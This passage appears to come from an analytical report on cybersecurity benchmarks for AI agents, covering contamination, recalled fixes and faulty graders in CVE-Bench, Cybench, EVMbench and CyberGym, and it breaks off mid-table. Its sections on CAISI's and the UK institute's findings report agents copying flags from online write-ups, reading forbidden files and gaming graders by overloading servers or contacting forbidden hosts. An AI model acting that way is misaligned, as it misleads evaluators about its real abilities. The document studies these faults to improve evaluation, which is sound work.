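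Endor Labs confirmed 182 cases of cheating and attributed 137 of them to training recall. In these cases, the agent's code contained details it was very unlikely to have invented, such as long comments identical to the developers', the same typos, or CVE numbers that appeared in the fix but not in the task. The company had told agents that recovering an existing fix in any way was cheating, but an agent may be unable to ignore a fix it remembers, even though it can obey a ban on web searches.

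After the audit, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 completed securely in the agent program Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. This drop does not isolate the effect of recall, because Endor Labs also changed its security scoring and penalized agents that had copied a fixed version left in the workspace. The task set seems to have changed too, since the published percentages fit 166 tasks before and 179 after.

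Recall was the most common form of cheating, but it was rare. Endor Labs re-evaluated 17 combinations of model and agent software. If each attempted 179 tasks, the 137 cases of recall would be about 4.5% of all attempts. The true rate may be higher, because the audit could identify only recall that left distinctive text.

The company published its count in a blog post, but academic work on another benchmark found a similar rate. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026), agents worked on tasks drawn from public security fixes, and 13 of 313 completions (4%) reproduced a block of the reference solution. Removing those tasks changed the measured effects of the memory files by at most three percentage points. Agents can also find the answer during the test instead of recalling it from training. *AuraForge* (2026) recorded this in 16% of SusVibes runs where agents had access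 to the project's history and the internet.

A looser measure of similarity gives much higher figures. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written repairs with the developers' fixes for 300 C and C++ vulnerabilities in the SEC-bench benchmark. Their measure ignores comments and message wording, and accounts for which lines each repair adds or removes and how the surrounding code works. They tested each model on its own with only the relevant code, and then as an agent with the whole repository, a crash report and tools for running the program.

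| Model | Close matches, model alone | Close matches, as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

Shen and colleagues call the close matches memorized patches and suggest that seeing more of the project helps a model recall the fix. But many security fixes are short, and two programmers repairing the invented read_chunk independently might well write the same length check. Having the crash report and being able to test repairs would also help an agent work out the developers' fix without recalling it. The 25% average for agents is therefore better read as an upper estimate of close copying than as a measure of memorization.

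The team's own benchmark, PatchBench, makes copying harder. They moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same projects, then renamed variables and rearranged the nearby code so that the original fix no longer applied. Close matches to the original fix fell to almost zero. Some of this drop would be expected even if a model remembered the fix, because a repair for rearranged code has to look different. The team also chose flaws whose fixes are far from where the program crashes, so an obvious check at the crash site would no longer match the original fix.

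Pass rates changed far less. A fix usually passes if the program no longer crashes on the known proof-of-concept input. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Sol with the agent program Codex repaired 97.3% of the SEC-bench flaws and 97.2% of those in PatchBench, so it did not need a memorized fix to pass. But the test is lenient, and when Shen and colleagues also checked related inputs and whether the program still behaved correctly, the success rate on PatchBench was 59.2%. Applying these stricter checks to the same flaws before and after rewriting the code would better measure what recall contributes.

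Other evidence also suggests that recall cannot explain most successful repairs. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 past bugs and the tests that developers had written for their fixes. Agents could often stop the crash but did poorly on the developers' tests, which an exact copy of the developers' fix would have passed. Telling agents how to build and test the project also raised their rate of stopping crashes in C and C++ code by about 20%, which would be surprising if they were mainly reciting fixes.

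Familiarity with a project does not guarantee secure code either. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents sometimes claimed to remember a project's original code, but it did not check whether their recall was accurate. Insecure code elsewhere in the project could still lead them to write vulnerable code. Public repositories also contain flawed versions of functions, so a model may recall one of those instead of the secure version.

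In general bug fixing, the effect of contamination on scores seems to be shrinking. *BenchChecker* (2026) identified tasks in SWE-bench Verified and a multi-language benchmark that models had probably seen. Removing these tasks from the results lowered the ten leading systems' success rates on medium-difficulty tasks by more than 20% of their original value. The drop was 40% for systems from 2023 and 5% for those from 2025.

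The paper attributes this trend to better generalization in newer models. Some contamination may also have become harder to detect, since BenchChecker relies only on the text models produce. The effect on scores could still be small even though OpenAI found that recent models remember some of the fixes, because a capable model may remember a fix it could have written anyway.

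## Leaked solutions and faulty grading in Cybench, CVE-Bench and EVMbench

An agent doesn't need to have memorized an answer if it can find one during the test. Agent benchmarks are open to three faults, which move scores in different directions:

- The answer is within the agent's reach (solution contamination), which raises scores.
- The grader accepts something other than the intended task, which also raises scores. A grader that rejects valid work lowers them.
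- The answer key is wrong. If it lists a flaw that doesn't exist, an agent loses credit for correctly leaving it out and gains credit for reporting it.

### How Cybench and CVE-Bench grade an agent

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from capture-the-flag contests, in which human hackers compete to recover secret strings called flags. Each flag is hidden in a vulnerable program or a set of files, and an agent passes by submitting it. The grader only checks whether the submitted string matches the flag, which leaves little room for error but doesn't show how the agent got the flag.

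*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 critical flaws in web applications, taken from CVE records published in May and June 2024. The agent attacks a running copy of the application. Instead of submitting a string, it must cause one of eight effects, such as taking the site offline, changing its database or logging in as the administrator. A grading program running beside the application checks for these effects. Each task has a "one-day" version, in which the agent receives the public description of the flaw, and a "zero-day" version, in which it has to find a flaw by itself.

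The team wrote a working attack for each flaw to make sure that every task was possible, and each attack took between 5 and 24 hours of work. But the grader gives credit for any of the eight effects, whichever flaw the agent used to cause it. One task centers on a flaw in the payroll page of a management program, but AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, broke in through an easier flaw in the login form.

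Whether that success is an artifact depends on what it is used to show. A real attacker would use any weakness that works, so the result is fair evidence that the agent can break into a badly written website, but not that it can exploit the flaw in the CVE record. The grader can also undercount successes, because it gives no credit for a damaging attack that causes none of the eight effects.

### Cheating in CAISI's test records

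In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI models, published the results of searching its own test transcripts for cheating. Language models screened the transcripts, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it. It distinguishes solution contamination from "grader gaming", in which an agent satisfies the automated scoring without doing the intended task.

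Many Cybench challenges have write-ups online, because contestants and organizers post solutions after a contest. CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a challenge with the help of such a page, and one in which OpenAI's earlier model o3 did. It found none for the other nine models in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. In some of the four instances, the agent copied the flag itself from the page.

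These cases made up 0.3% of the Cybench records. The effect on a single model could be larger, because the records include many attempts by models that never used a published solution. If GPT-5 tried each of the 40 challenges once, using three published solutions could have raised its score by up to 7.5 percentage points. The effect would be smaller if it made several attempts per challenge, but CAISI does not give the number of attempts.

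Agents can also find an answer without searching the web. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file. The agents were not supposed to read the file, but nothing stopped them.

CVE-Bench had more successful cheating, all of it grader gaming. CAISI uses a private version that combines public tasks with its own, and it reviewed 15 of these tasks. Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o all passed tasks without using the intended flaw. One task required exploiting a specific flaw that sends the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead overloaded the server with data, and the grader accepted this because the site had stopped responding. Several models found the same loopholes, so the fault lay more in particular tasks than in particular models.

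At least 4.8% of attempts on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench succeeded in this way. The share of successes that were false must be higher, because the 4.8% is out of all attempts, including failures. If 20% of attempts had succeeded, for example, nearly a quarter of the successes would have been false.

CAISI found that successful cheating was rare on most of its benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug fixes that OpenAI had checked for memorized answers, models looked up newer code in 0.1% of the records and gamed the tests in 0.2%. Attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess was right. On CVE-Bench, some models edited their own copy of the target's source code to make it easier to attack, which had no effect on the server.

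CAISI's screening tool may have missed cases of cheating, so the percentages are lower bounds. The records also came from tests that CAISI had run for other purposes, in which the number of attempts varied by model and task. Three instances for GPT-5 and one for o3 are therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 cheats more often, although a more capable agent would plausibly be better at finding solutions online.

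Newer models still try to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on finding flags in simulated environments, and that all five used shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited.

### Corrections to CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench's developers had released a corrected version before CAISI published its findings. They were also involved in a wider review of agent benchmarks, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks, including Cybench. Seven had faulty tasks, with problems such as shortcuts or impossible goals, and seven had graders that did not reliably distinguish success from failure. The team then used the checklist to revise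 CVE-Bench.

*CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes two main corrections. One concerns attacks that make a web application send a request to a forbidden server. In a trial run, an agent based on GPT-4o kept passing a task that should have been too difficult for it. The agent had contacted the forbidden server directly, and the grader had checked only whether the server received a request. The server now accepts requests only from the web application, and this change lowered agents' success rates by up to 10 percentage points.

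The other correction concerns time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker works out what a database contains from how long it takes to respond. The old grader searched the database's log for a command that causes a delay. But the command could appear in a part of the query that the database never ran, so agents could pass without a working attack. Agents must now extract data to pass. Success rates fell by up to 32.5 points.

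The developers write that the corrections affected only three tasks and nine tasks. Out of 40 tasks, those would account for falls of at most 7.5 and 22.5 points, but the actual falls were larger. The likely explanation is that the grader checks for all the effects in every task, so a loose check for one effect can let an agent pass tasks designed around another. The task in the trial run is an example, since the developers' own attack for it created a file and did not involve the forbidden server. The figures of three and nine may count only the tasks designed around each kind of attack.

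*CyberEvolver* (2026), which introduces a system that improves hacking agents, gives rough estimates of the best one-day scores before and after each correction:

| Corrected check | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Five attempts, before | Five attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based SQL injection | 29% | 7% | 57.5% | 12.5% |
| Request to a forbidden server | 8% | 7% | 22.5% | 12.5% |

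With five attempts, a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so an agent that occasionally stumbles on a loophole benefits more from five attempts than from one. For the forbidden server, scores fell by one point with a single attempt and by ten points with five.

The estimates do not fully agree with the developers' account, since a fall from 57.5% to 12.5% is 45 points, not 32.5. But the smaller drop leads to much the same conclusion. If no agent scored above 12.5% after the correction, an agent that lost 32.5 points had scored at most 45% before it, so at least 72% of its apparent successes were false. The original CVE-Bench paper also gives two figures for the best one-day result, 13% and 25%, so the starting point is unclear.

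The developers also corrected several smaller faults. In two tasks, the grader treated a failed login as a success. In the payroll task that AutoGPT passed, anyone could open the administrator's page without a password. The benchmark now generates its secret strings at the start of each run, so a model cannot have memorized them. Version 2.1 stopped counting file uploads as a success and began counting running code on the server instead.

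The corrected version still had at least one fault. In the tasks based on WordPress, a program for running websites, the grader compares the site before and after the attack. *CyberEvolver* reports that the grader sometimes recorded the "before" state while WordPress was still setting up its database. It then counted the rest of the setup as the result of an attack, so an agent could pass without doing anything. The *CyberEvolver* team made the grader wait until setup was complete, but did not report how much this changed scores.

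Old versions of benchmarks remain in use after a correction. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench without being given descriptions of the flaws or the source code. According to *CyberEvolver*, OpenAI used 34 of the 40 tasks from version 1.0, which had the faulty checks. Much of that score may reflect real ability, since GPT-5.3-Codex is far more capable than GPT-4o and may be able to solve the tasks without the loopholes. But nobody can tell how much from the score alone, and comparing it with results on version 2.1 would be misleading.

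Broken tasks lower scores rather than inflate them. NYU CTF Bench has 200 contest challenges, and *CyberEvolver* left out eight that would not start reliably or lacked a necessary file. An agent that solved every working challenge would have scored 96% on the full set. Another challenge left old processes running after each connection, which could eventually use up the memory and make it fail.

### EVMbench and the OpenZeppelin audit

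EVMbench tests agents on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold large amounts of money. OpenAI released it in February 2026 with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm. According to OpenAI's paper, as quoted in TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*, it contains 120 vulnerabilities from 40 codebases. Most come from Code4rena contests, where independent auditors compete to find flaws. Others come from security reviews of Tempo, a blockchain for payments.

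The benchmark has three kinds of task. In "detect" tasks, the agent writes an audit report, and a language model judges whether the report contains each flaw in the answer key. In "patch" tasks, the agent repairs the code. In "exploit" tasks, it tries to steal funds on a simulated blockchain, and the grader replays the transactions and checks the balances. At launch, the best agents detected 45.6% of the flaws and scored 72.2% on the exploit tasks.

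OpenAI's team gave agents no internet access and tried to cheat its own exploit graders so that it could close any loopholes. Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* adds that every task comes with an answer key to verify that it is solvable. But the quality of a detect task still depends on the quality of its list of flaws.

OpenZeppelin (2026) examined part of that list two weeks after the launch. The company audits smart contracts and publishes a widely used library of contract code. It first objected that most of the vulnerabilities came from public reports that the models had probably seen in training. It therefore limited its review to audits from after August 2025, and judged that four "high-severity" flaws in this group were not real:

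- **Repeated withdrawals.** The answer key has an attacker withdrawing funds several times before the contract updates its records. According to OpenZeppelin, the contract still subtracts every withdrawal, and if the total exceeds what the attacker owns, the whole transaction fails.
- **Reused payment vouchers.** The supposed flaw lets someone use a signed voucher again on another network. But the signature covers the identity of the network, so it would not be valid elsewhere.
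- **Subtraction below zero.** In older versions of the programming language, subtracting too much from a small number wraps around to a huge one. The version used for this contract stops with an error.
- **Double refunds.** An attacker supposedly cancels the same order twice. The first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract refuses to cancel an order that has no owner.

OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells audits that AI agents might replace, and its post ends by promising news about its own AI security tools. This is a reason to want independent confirmation, but the claims are specific enough for other researchers to check by running the contracts.

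OpenZeppelin's explanation for the errors, that public contest data is uneven in quality, is less convincing. All four disputed flaws are in Tempo contracts, and OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes those scenarios as coming from Tempo's own security auditing. The four errors therefore give little indication of how many contest findings are wrong. They also illustrate a tradeoff in the newest tasks, which had the least risk of memorization but also the least outside scrutiny.

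### How far the disputed flaws could move a score

Each of the 120 flaws is worth 0.83 points on the detect tasks, so four are worth 3.3 points. An agent that found every real flaw and correctly left out the disputed ones would score 96.7%. For other agents, the effect of removing the four depends on how many of them the agent had reported. If an agent got credit for s flaws in total and k of the disputed ones, then:

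corrected score = (s − k) ÷ 116

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested 26 combinations of model and agent software on the original 120 flaws. The last two columns of the table show the formula applied to five of those results.

| Agent | Flaws credited | Published score | Corrected score if it reported none of the four | Corrected score if it reported all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
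| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57 | 47.5% | 49.1% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | 45 | 37.5% | 38.8% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenCode | 43 | 35.8% | 37.1% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 34 | 28.3% | 29.3% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 13.8% |

The four errors change no score in the table by more than three points, so OpenZeppelin is only partly right that they could "meaningfully reshape any tool's score and reorder a leaderboard". Ten of the 26 combinations got credit for between 31 and 35 flaws, and their order could easily change. Opus 4.6 would stay in first place whatever it had reported, because it leads by 12 flaws.

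That order was already uncertain because Peng and colleagues ran most combinations only once, and running the same model in different agent software changed its score by up to five points. Four wrong answers therefore matter about as much as the choice of software.

An invalid flaw would matter more on the exploit tasks, which cover only 24 flaws, each worth 4.2 points. If the grader works, an invalid flaw could only lower the score, because an agent cannot steal money through a flaw that doesn't exist. If all four disputed flaws were among the 24, no agent could score above 83%. That is unlikely if the developers confirmed that every task had a solution, as Paradigm writes.

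### OpenAI's revised figures

OpenAI has since reduced the number of vulnerabilities listed on its launch page from 120 to 117. The page does not explain the change or mention OpenZeppelin. It now lists an exploit score of 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex, down from 72.2%, and 33.3% for the older GPT-5, up from the 31.9% in VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches EVMbench*.

The new scores are what one would expect if OpenAI had removed one of the 24 exploit flaws and left the other results alone:

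| Model | Old score | Points out of 24 | New score | Points out of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.2% | 17.33 | 71.0% | 16.33 |
| GPT-5 | 31.9% | 7.67 | 33.3% | 7.67 |

GPT-5.3-Codex lost exactly one point and GPT-5 lost none. A test from a later version of OpenAI's paper, cited by Peng and colleagues, also supports this reading. In that test, hints raised an agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%, which correspond to 15 and 22 out of 23.

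If this is right, GPT-5.3-Codex had passed the task that OpenAI removed, so the task was probably not impossible for agents. The flaw may have been real but unsuitable for some other reason, or the grader may have accepted an attack that should not have counted. OpenAI removed three flaws in total, while OpenZeppelin disputed four. The correction may be a partial response to the audit, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

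### Errors by the judge and unpenalized false alarms

Another possible source of error in the detect tasks is that a language model decides whether a report describes a flaw listed in the answer key. Peng and colleagues tested this judge with altered reports. GPT-5, the judge that OpenAI used, accepted all 120 reports that described the right flaw in slightly different words. It also accepted 3 of 120 reports that described the wrong flaw, and 4 of 120 wrong reports that began with a claim to match the answer key. Two newer models each made one mistake of either kind.

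Errors of this size have little effect on an agent's score. Suppose an agent finds 54 of the 120 flaws and submits a wrong finding for each of the other 66. A judge that accepts 2.5% of wrong findings would credit it with between one and two extra flaws on average, raising its score from 45% to about 46.4%.

The lack of a penalty for false alarms could matter more. EVMbench measures recall, so an agent can raise its score by reporting every possible flaw it finds. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no reliable way to tell whether an extra finding is a false alarm or a real flaw that the human auditors missed. Without a penalty, the disputed flaws also favor less careful agents, because an agent that reports any code resembling a familiar attack is likely to get credit for some of them, while one that checks whether the attack would work gets none.

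### EVMbench scores on newer attacks

OpenZeppelin and Peng's team both suspect that pre-training contamination raised EVMbench scores. Peng's team estimates that about 36 of the 40 code collections date from before August 2025. To test models on code they could not have seen, the team collected 22 real thefts, each involving a single flaw, that happened after the last tested model came out in mid-February 2026.

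Seven of the eight agents tested scored higher at detection on the new cases than on EVMbench, including Claude Opus 4.6, which rose from 47.5% to 65%. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, falling from 37.5% to 30%. Peng and colleagues emphasize the changes in ranking, but the overall rise is at least as important because it suggests that the agents could find flaws they had not memorized. The rise does not rule out contamination on EVMbench, since flaws that thieves exploited may be easier to notice than ones from audit contests.

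The best agent in their tests scored 61% on EVMbench's exploit tasks, but none of five agents managed a profitable attack on any of the 22 new cases. The new test was also much harder. Agents had six hours to obtain the necessary tokens and end with a profit on a copy of a real blockchain, whereas EVMbench uses a small, clean simulation and gives partial credit for stealing some of the funds.

The 61-point gap therefore combines any effect of memorization with a large change in difficulty, which the study did not test separately. The models it tested date from February 2026 or earlier, so the zero is a poor guide to what current agents can do. Peng and colleagues have ties to the auditing business too. One works for BlockSec, a blockchain security company, and another did the research as an intern there.

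## CyberGym and vulnerabilities that are already public

CyberGym is a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. An agent passes by producing an input that crashes the vulnerable program, so wrong labels and irrelevant cues don't help it. But the fixes for all these vulnerabilities were already public, and a model may have seen them in training. The best scores rose from about 12% in 2025 to more than 80% in 2026. Models remembering the fixes is unlikely to explain most of this rise, but the direct tests for this are small, and none covers the strongest models.

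### From crash records to test tasks

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes its vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has found over 13,000 flaws in open-source software. OSS-Fuzz feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs until one makes it fail, a method called fuzzing. It also adds sanitizers to each program, which are checks that stop the program and print a report when it misuses memory.

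OSS-Fuzz saves the input that caused a crash and retries it every day on the latest code. When the crash stops, the fix must be among the previous day's commits, and CyberGym searched those to find the exact one. This provided the code just before and just after the fix, along with an input that triggers the flaw. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the developers' commit message as a description of the flaw, leaving out how to repair it. The median description has 24 words, and the median project has 387,491 lines of code.

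In the standard task, the agent gets the description and the unpatched code. It can submit inputs to a running copy of the program and see whether they cause a crash. The grader runs the agent's input on the unpatched and patched versions, and the agent passes if only the unpatched version crashes.

One task concerns the image software GraphicsMagick. According to the task description, the function ReadMNGImage does not check that a file's mng_LOOP section is at least five bytes long. An agent based on GPT-4.1 found the function, studied a sample image in the repository, and wrote a file with an empty mng_LOOP section. That file had no effect, but when the agent added a single byte to the section, the program read past the end of its memory and crashed.

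### What the crash test removes and what it leaves

Each program in CyberGym has a known input that crashes it, so nobody has to judge whether the flaw exists or which of several changed functions contains it. Errors in those judgments caused many of the wrong labels in BigVul and Devign. The agent has to make the program crash, so it cannot score by guessing from function length or a project's coding habits. To limit duplicates, CyberGym removed tasks that shared a patch and crashed in similar ways.

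Some grading faults remained. If a patch is incomplete, a correct input crashes the "fixed" version too, and the grader rejects the input. Wang and colleagues found 18 incomplete patches and replaced those fixed versions with later ones. Two of the researchers also checked 150 of the tasks they had kept and found six (4%) whose descriptions lacked the information needed to locate the flaw.

The main remaining artifact is that the answers are public. The fixes are in the projects' repositories, and some commit messages link to Google's bug report. This could allow both pre-training contamination and solution contamination. In the GraphicsMagick run, the agent downloaded a missing tool, so it had at least some network access.

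### Scores before and after the knowledge cut-off

In the preprint of *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested for pre-training contamination by comparing two models' scores on flaws disclosed before and after each model's knowledge cut-off. They saw no strong effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on the earlier flaws and 12.1% on the later ones, while GPT-4.1's score fell from 9.7% to 5.6%.

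The 2026 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adds two models, significance tests, and the number of tasks in each group. It also changes Claude's second figure to 12.5%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Cut-off | Solved, earlier flaws | Solved, later flaws | Change in points | 95% range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
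| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | +0.6 | −6.5 to +7.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | −4.1 | −8.2 to 0.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | September 2024 | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | +0.2 | −5.0 to +5.4 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | +0.4 | −2.4 to +3.2 |

A success rate p measured on n tasks has a standard error of √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]. For GPT-4.1, this is 1.9 points on the later flaws and 0.8 on the earlier ones, so the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 2.1 points (the square root of the sum of their squares). The drop of 4.1 points is therefore about two standard errors, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

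In the team's own tests, the drop falls a little short of statistical significance. Their Z-test pools both groups to estimate a standard error of 2.6 points, so the drop is 1.6 standard errors. If the cut-off made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 11% of the time.

The comparison included so few later flaws that it could easily miss a real effect. It had at least an 80% chance of detecting a drop for GPT-4.1 only if the model's true success rate on later flaws was about 3.3% or lower, a third of its rate on earlier ones. The result rules out that GPT-4.1 relied almost entirely on recall, but recall could still have contributed a good deal.

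GPT-4.1's drop may also have been partly due to chance. o4-mini, which has the same cut-off, did slightly better on the later flaws than on the earlier ones, though it solved only four of them. Without descriptions, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of all the flaws and 3.5% of the later ones (5 of 142). The four models together solved 32 later tasks, where 36 or 37 would be expected from their earlier rates. The four results are not independent, because the models shared many of the later tasks.

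The later flaws might also have been easier or harder to reproduce than the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues compared the length of the original crashing inputs, a rough sign of difficulty, and found similar distributions in both groups. But 1,368 of the tasks came from ARVO, an existing dataset that ended in July 2024, and the team collected the other 139. Nearly all the flaws from after GPT-4.1's cut-off are in the team's own collection, so any difference in how the two datasets were built would look like an effect of the cut-off.

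CyberGym can't be used to compare current models' results on flaws published before and after their cut-offs. The newest flaw in its 1,507 tasks became public in April 2025, before the May 2025 cut-off of Claude Opus 4.5 and presumably before the cut-offs of the models that followed.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026), from the same research group, repeated the comparison with newer flaws. The benchmark has 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects. The agent gets no description and must find a flaw, trigger it and repair it without breaking the program's other functions.

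| Model and budget per task | Success, earlier flaws | Success, later flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, $10 | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no cost limit | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.2, $10 | 21.7% | 13.0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Shi and colleagues describe performance before and after the cut-off as indistinguishable. The samples were again small. Judging by the percentages and p-values, Opus 4.5 was tested on about 69 flaws from after the cut-off and GPT-5.2 on about 46, of which it succeeded on six. GPT-5.2's success rate was 40% lower on these flaws than on earlier ones, close to GPT-4.1's 42% drop. Either drop could be chance, and GPT-5 and o4-mini showed no drop, but the results for GPT-5.2 are too uncertain to count as evidence that it did not rely on recall.

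### The rise in scores

The preprint's best result was 11.9%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet running in OpenHands, an open-source agent program. The preprint also counted inputs that crashed the patched version as successes, which would add 2.2 points to that figure. The ICLR version counts only reproductions of the target flaw, so 11.9% is the right figure to compare with later scores.

| Model | Agent software or tester | Flaws reproduced |
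|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenHands | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenHands | 17.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | OpenHands, 300 tasks | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's test | 66.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's test | 78.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's test | 83.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's test | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, network blocked | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | NVIDIA's agent, network blocked | 86.8% |

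Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, released with the model's announcement in April, described "a striking leap" on many benchmarks. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news article on Anthropic's tests. The other three Claude figures come from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and are based on one attempt per task.

NVIDIA published the GPT-5.5 results in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which also lists higher scores for two other companies' systems. Crystalline, based on Opus 4.6, scored 89.6%, and Microsoft's MDASHv2 scored 95.6%.

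Solution contamination may have affected some of these results. NVIDIA blocked network access for its own agent and searched the logs for attempts to look up the flaws. It lists MDASHv2's network access as unknown. Codex scored 83.5% with network access and added instructions for submitting answers, and 64.9% with neither. NVIDIA did not test the two changes separately, so online lookups may account for all, some or none of the difference.

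Larger budgets probably also contributed to the rise. Wang and colleagues stopped agents after 100 steps, and nearly half of Claude Sonnet 4's runs ended close to that limit without success. In the later benchmark by Shi and colleagues, removing the $10 limit raised Opus 4.6's score from 37.9% to 62.6%.

### How much of the rise recall could explain

If a model remembered the fix for every flaw, it would in effect have the patch in front of it. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this by giving GPT-4.1 different amounts of information:

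| Information given to the agent | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| Unpatched code only | 3.5% |
| Code and description (the standard task) | 9.4% |
| Also the crash report from the known input | 13.1% |
| Also the patch and the repaired code | 17.1% |

GPT-4.1 reproduced only 17.1% of the flaws even when given the crash report, the patch and the repaired code. Remembering every fix perfectly would therefore not have brought it near 80%, because it would still have had to build an input that reached the flaw. A stronger model could make better use of a remembered patch. A model that remembered the crashing input would need no skill to reproduce the flaw, but these inputs are often binary files hundreds of bytes long, and remembering one exactly is much harder than remembering what a patch changed.

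Scores also rose sharply when the model stayed the same. GPT-5.5 gained 22 points from a change of agent software, and Opus 4.6 scored 23 points higher in Crystalline than in Anthropic's test. GPT-5 went from 7.7% to 22.0% on the same 300 tasks when the team raised its reasoning effort from minimal to high. Each model's training data stayed the same, so more memorized material cannot explain the gains. More reasoning or better software may help a model use what it remembers, as when GPT-5.2 recalled a detail of Django's release history while reasoning about a task. But most of the added work was probably analysis and testing.

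If Mythos 5 relied on recall as much as GPT-4.1 appeared to, and so would lose 42% of its successes on new flaws, its score would fall from 83.8% to about 48%, still four times the 2025 result. This is a rough estimate, because nobody knows whether 42% is right for Mythos 5, or even for GPT-4.1.

Agents in the original study also found flaws that they could not have remembered. While working on the benchmark, they produced 759 inputs that crashed patched programs, and 35 of these still crashed the latest versions. Wang and colleagues traced those 35 inputs to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had been present for at least 969 days on average. They then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the current versions of 431 projects without vulnerability descriptions. GPT-4.1 found 7 new flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. Including the first nine, the total was 34, up from 15 in the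 preprint.

These discoveries prove that the agents had some real skill, but recall may still have contributed to their benchmark scores. The discoveries were also rare. GPT-5 found about one new flaw for every 80 programs it examined. Of the 34 flaws, 24 were null-pointer errors or stack overflows, which usually crash a program without giving an attacker control of it. Most CyberGym tasks involve other kinds of memory error.

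Without descriptions, newer models do much better than earlier ones. In an internal test, Anthropic gave models a fully patched program and an entry point for inputs, with no clues about where a flaw might be. Mythos 5 caused a memory-safety crash in 80.0% of about 830 cases and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. Anthropic chose cases with known crashing inputs, so these programs were probably easier to crash than typical software.

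Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) uses vulnerabilities collected after the period CyberGym covers and gives agents no internet access. In 60 tasks the agent must trigger a flaw without a description, and in 56 it must repair one. In November 2026, the leading model, Wonder, scored 80.4% overall. Even if it completed every repair task, that score requires success on about 60% of the trigger tasks. Some of the flaws may be older than Wonder's training cut-off, so this result does not exclude recall either.

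CyberBench has an artifact that lowers scores, because Vals AI counts a refusal to do security work as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% in its ordinary version and 74.6% with the access Anthropic gives verified security users.

### Reproducing a described flaw and finding an unknown one

In the invented image library, a CyberGym description might read "read_chunk copies data without checking its length." This would tell the agent which function contains the flaw and what triggers it. The agent would still have to build an image file that passes the program's other checks and delivers an overlong chunk to read_chunk. Even with a public report, human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a flaw in research that Wang and colleagues cite.

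The descriptions in CyberGym come from people who had already found and fixed the flaw, so they remove most of the search that an agent would need to do to find an unknown one. Without a description, the agent has to choose where to look among thousands of functions, form its own suspicions, drop the wrong ones, and decide when to give up, because there may be nothing to find.

The results for GPT-4.1 suggest how much the description helps, since its score was nearly three times as high with one as without. That comparison is a little unfair to discovery, because an agent without a description might find a different flaw and get no credit. Shi and colleagues counted those cases separately:

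| Model | Repaired a flaw when given the crashing input | Found and repaired any flaw | Found and repaired the recorded flaw |
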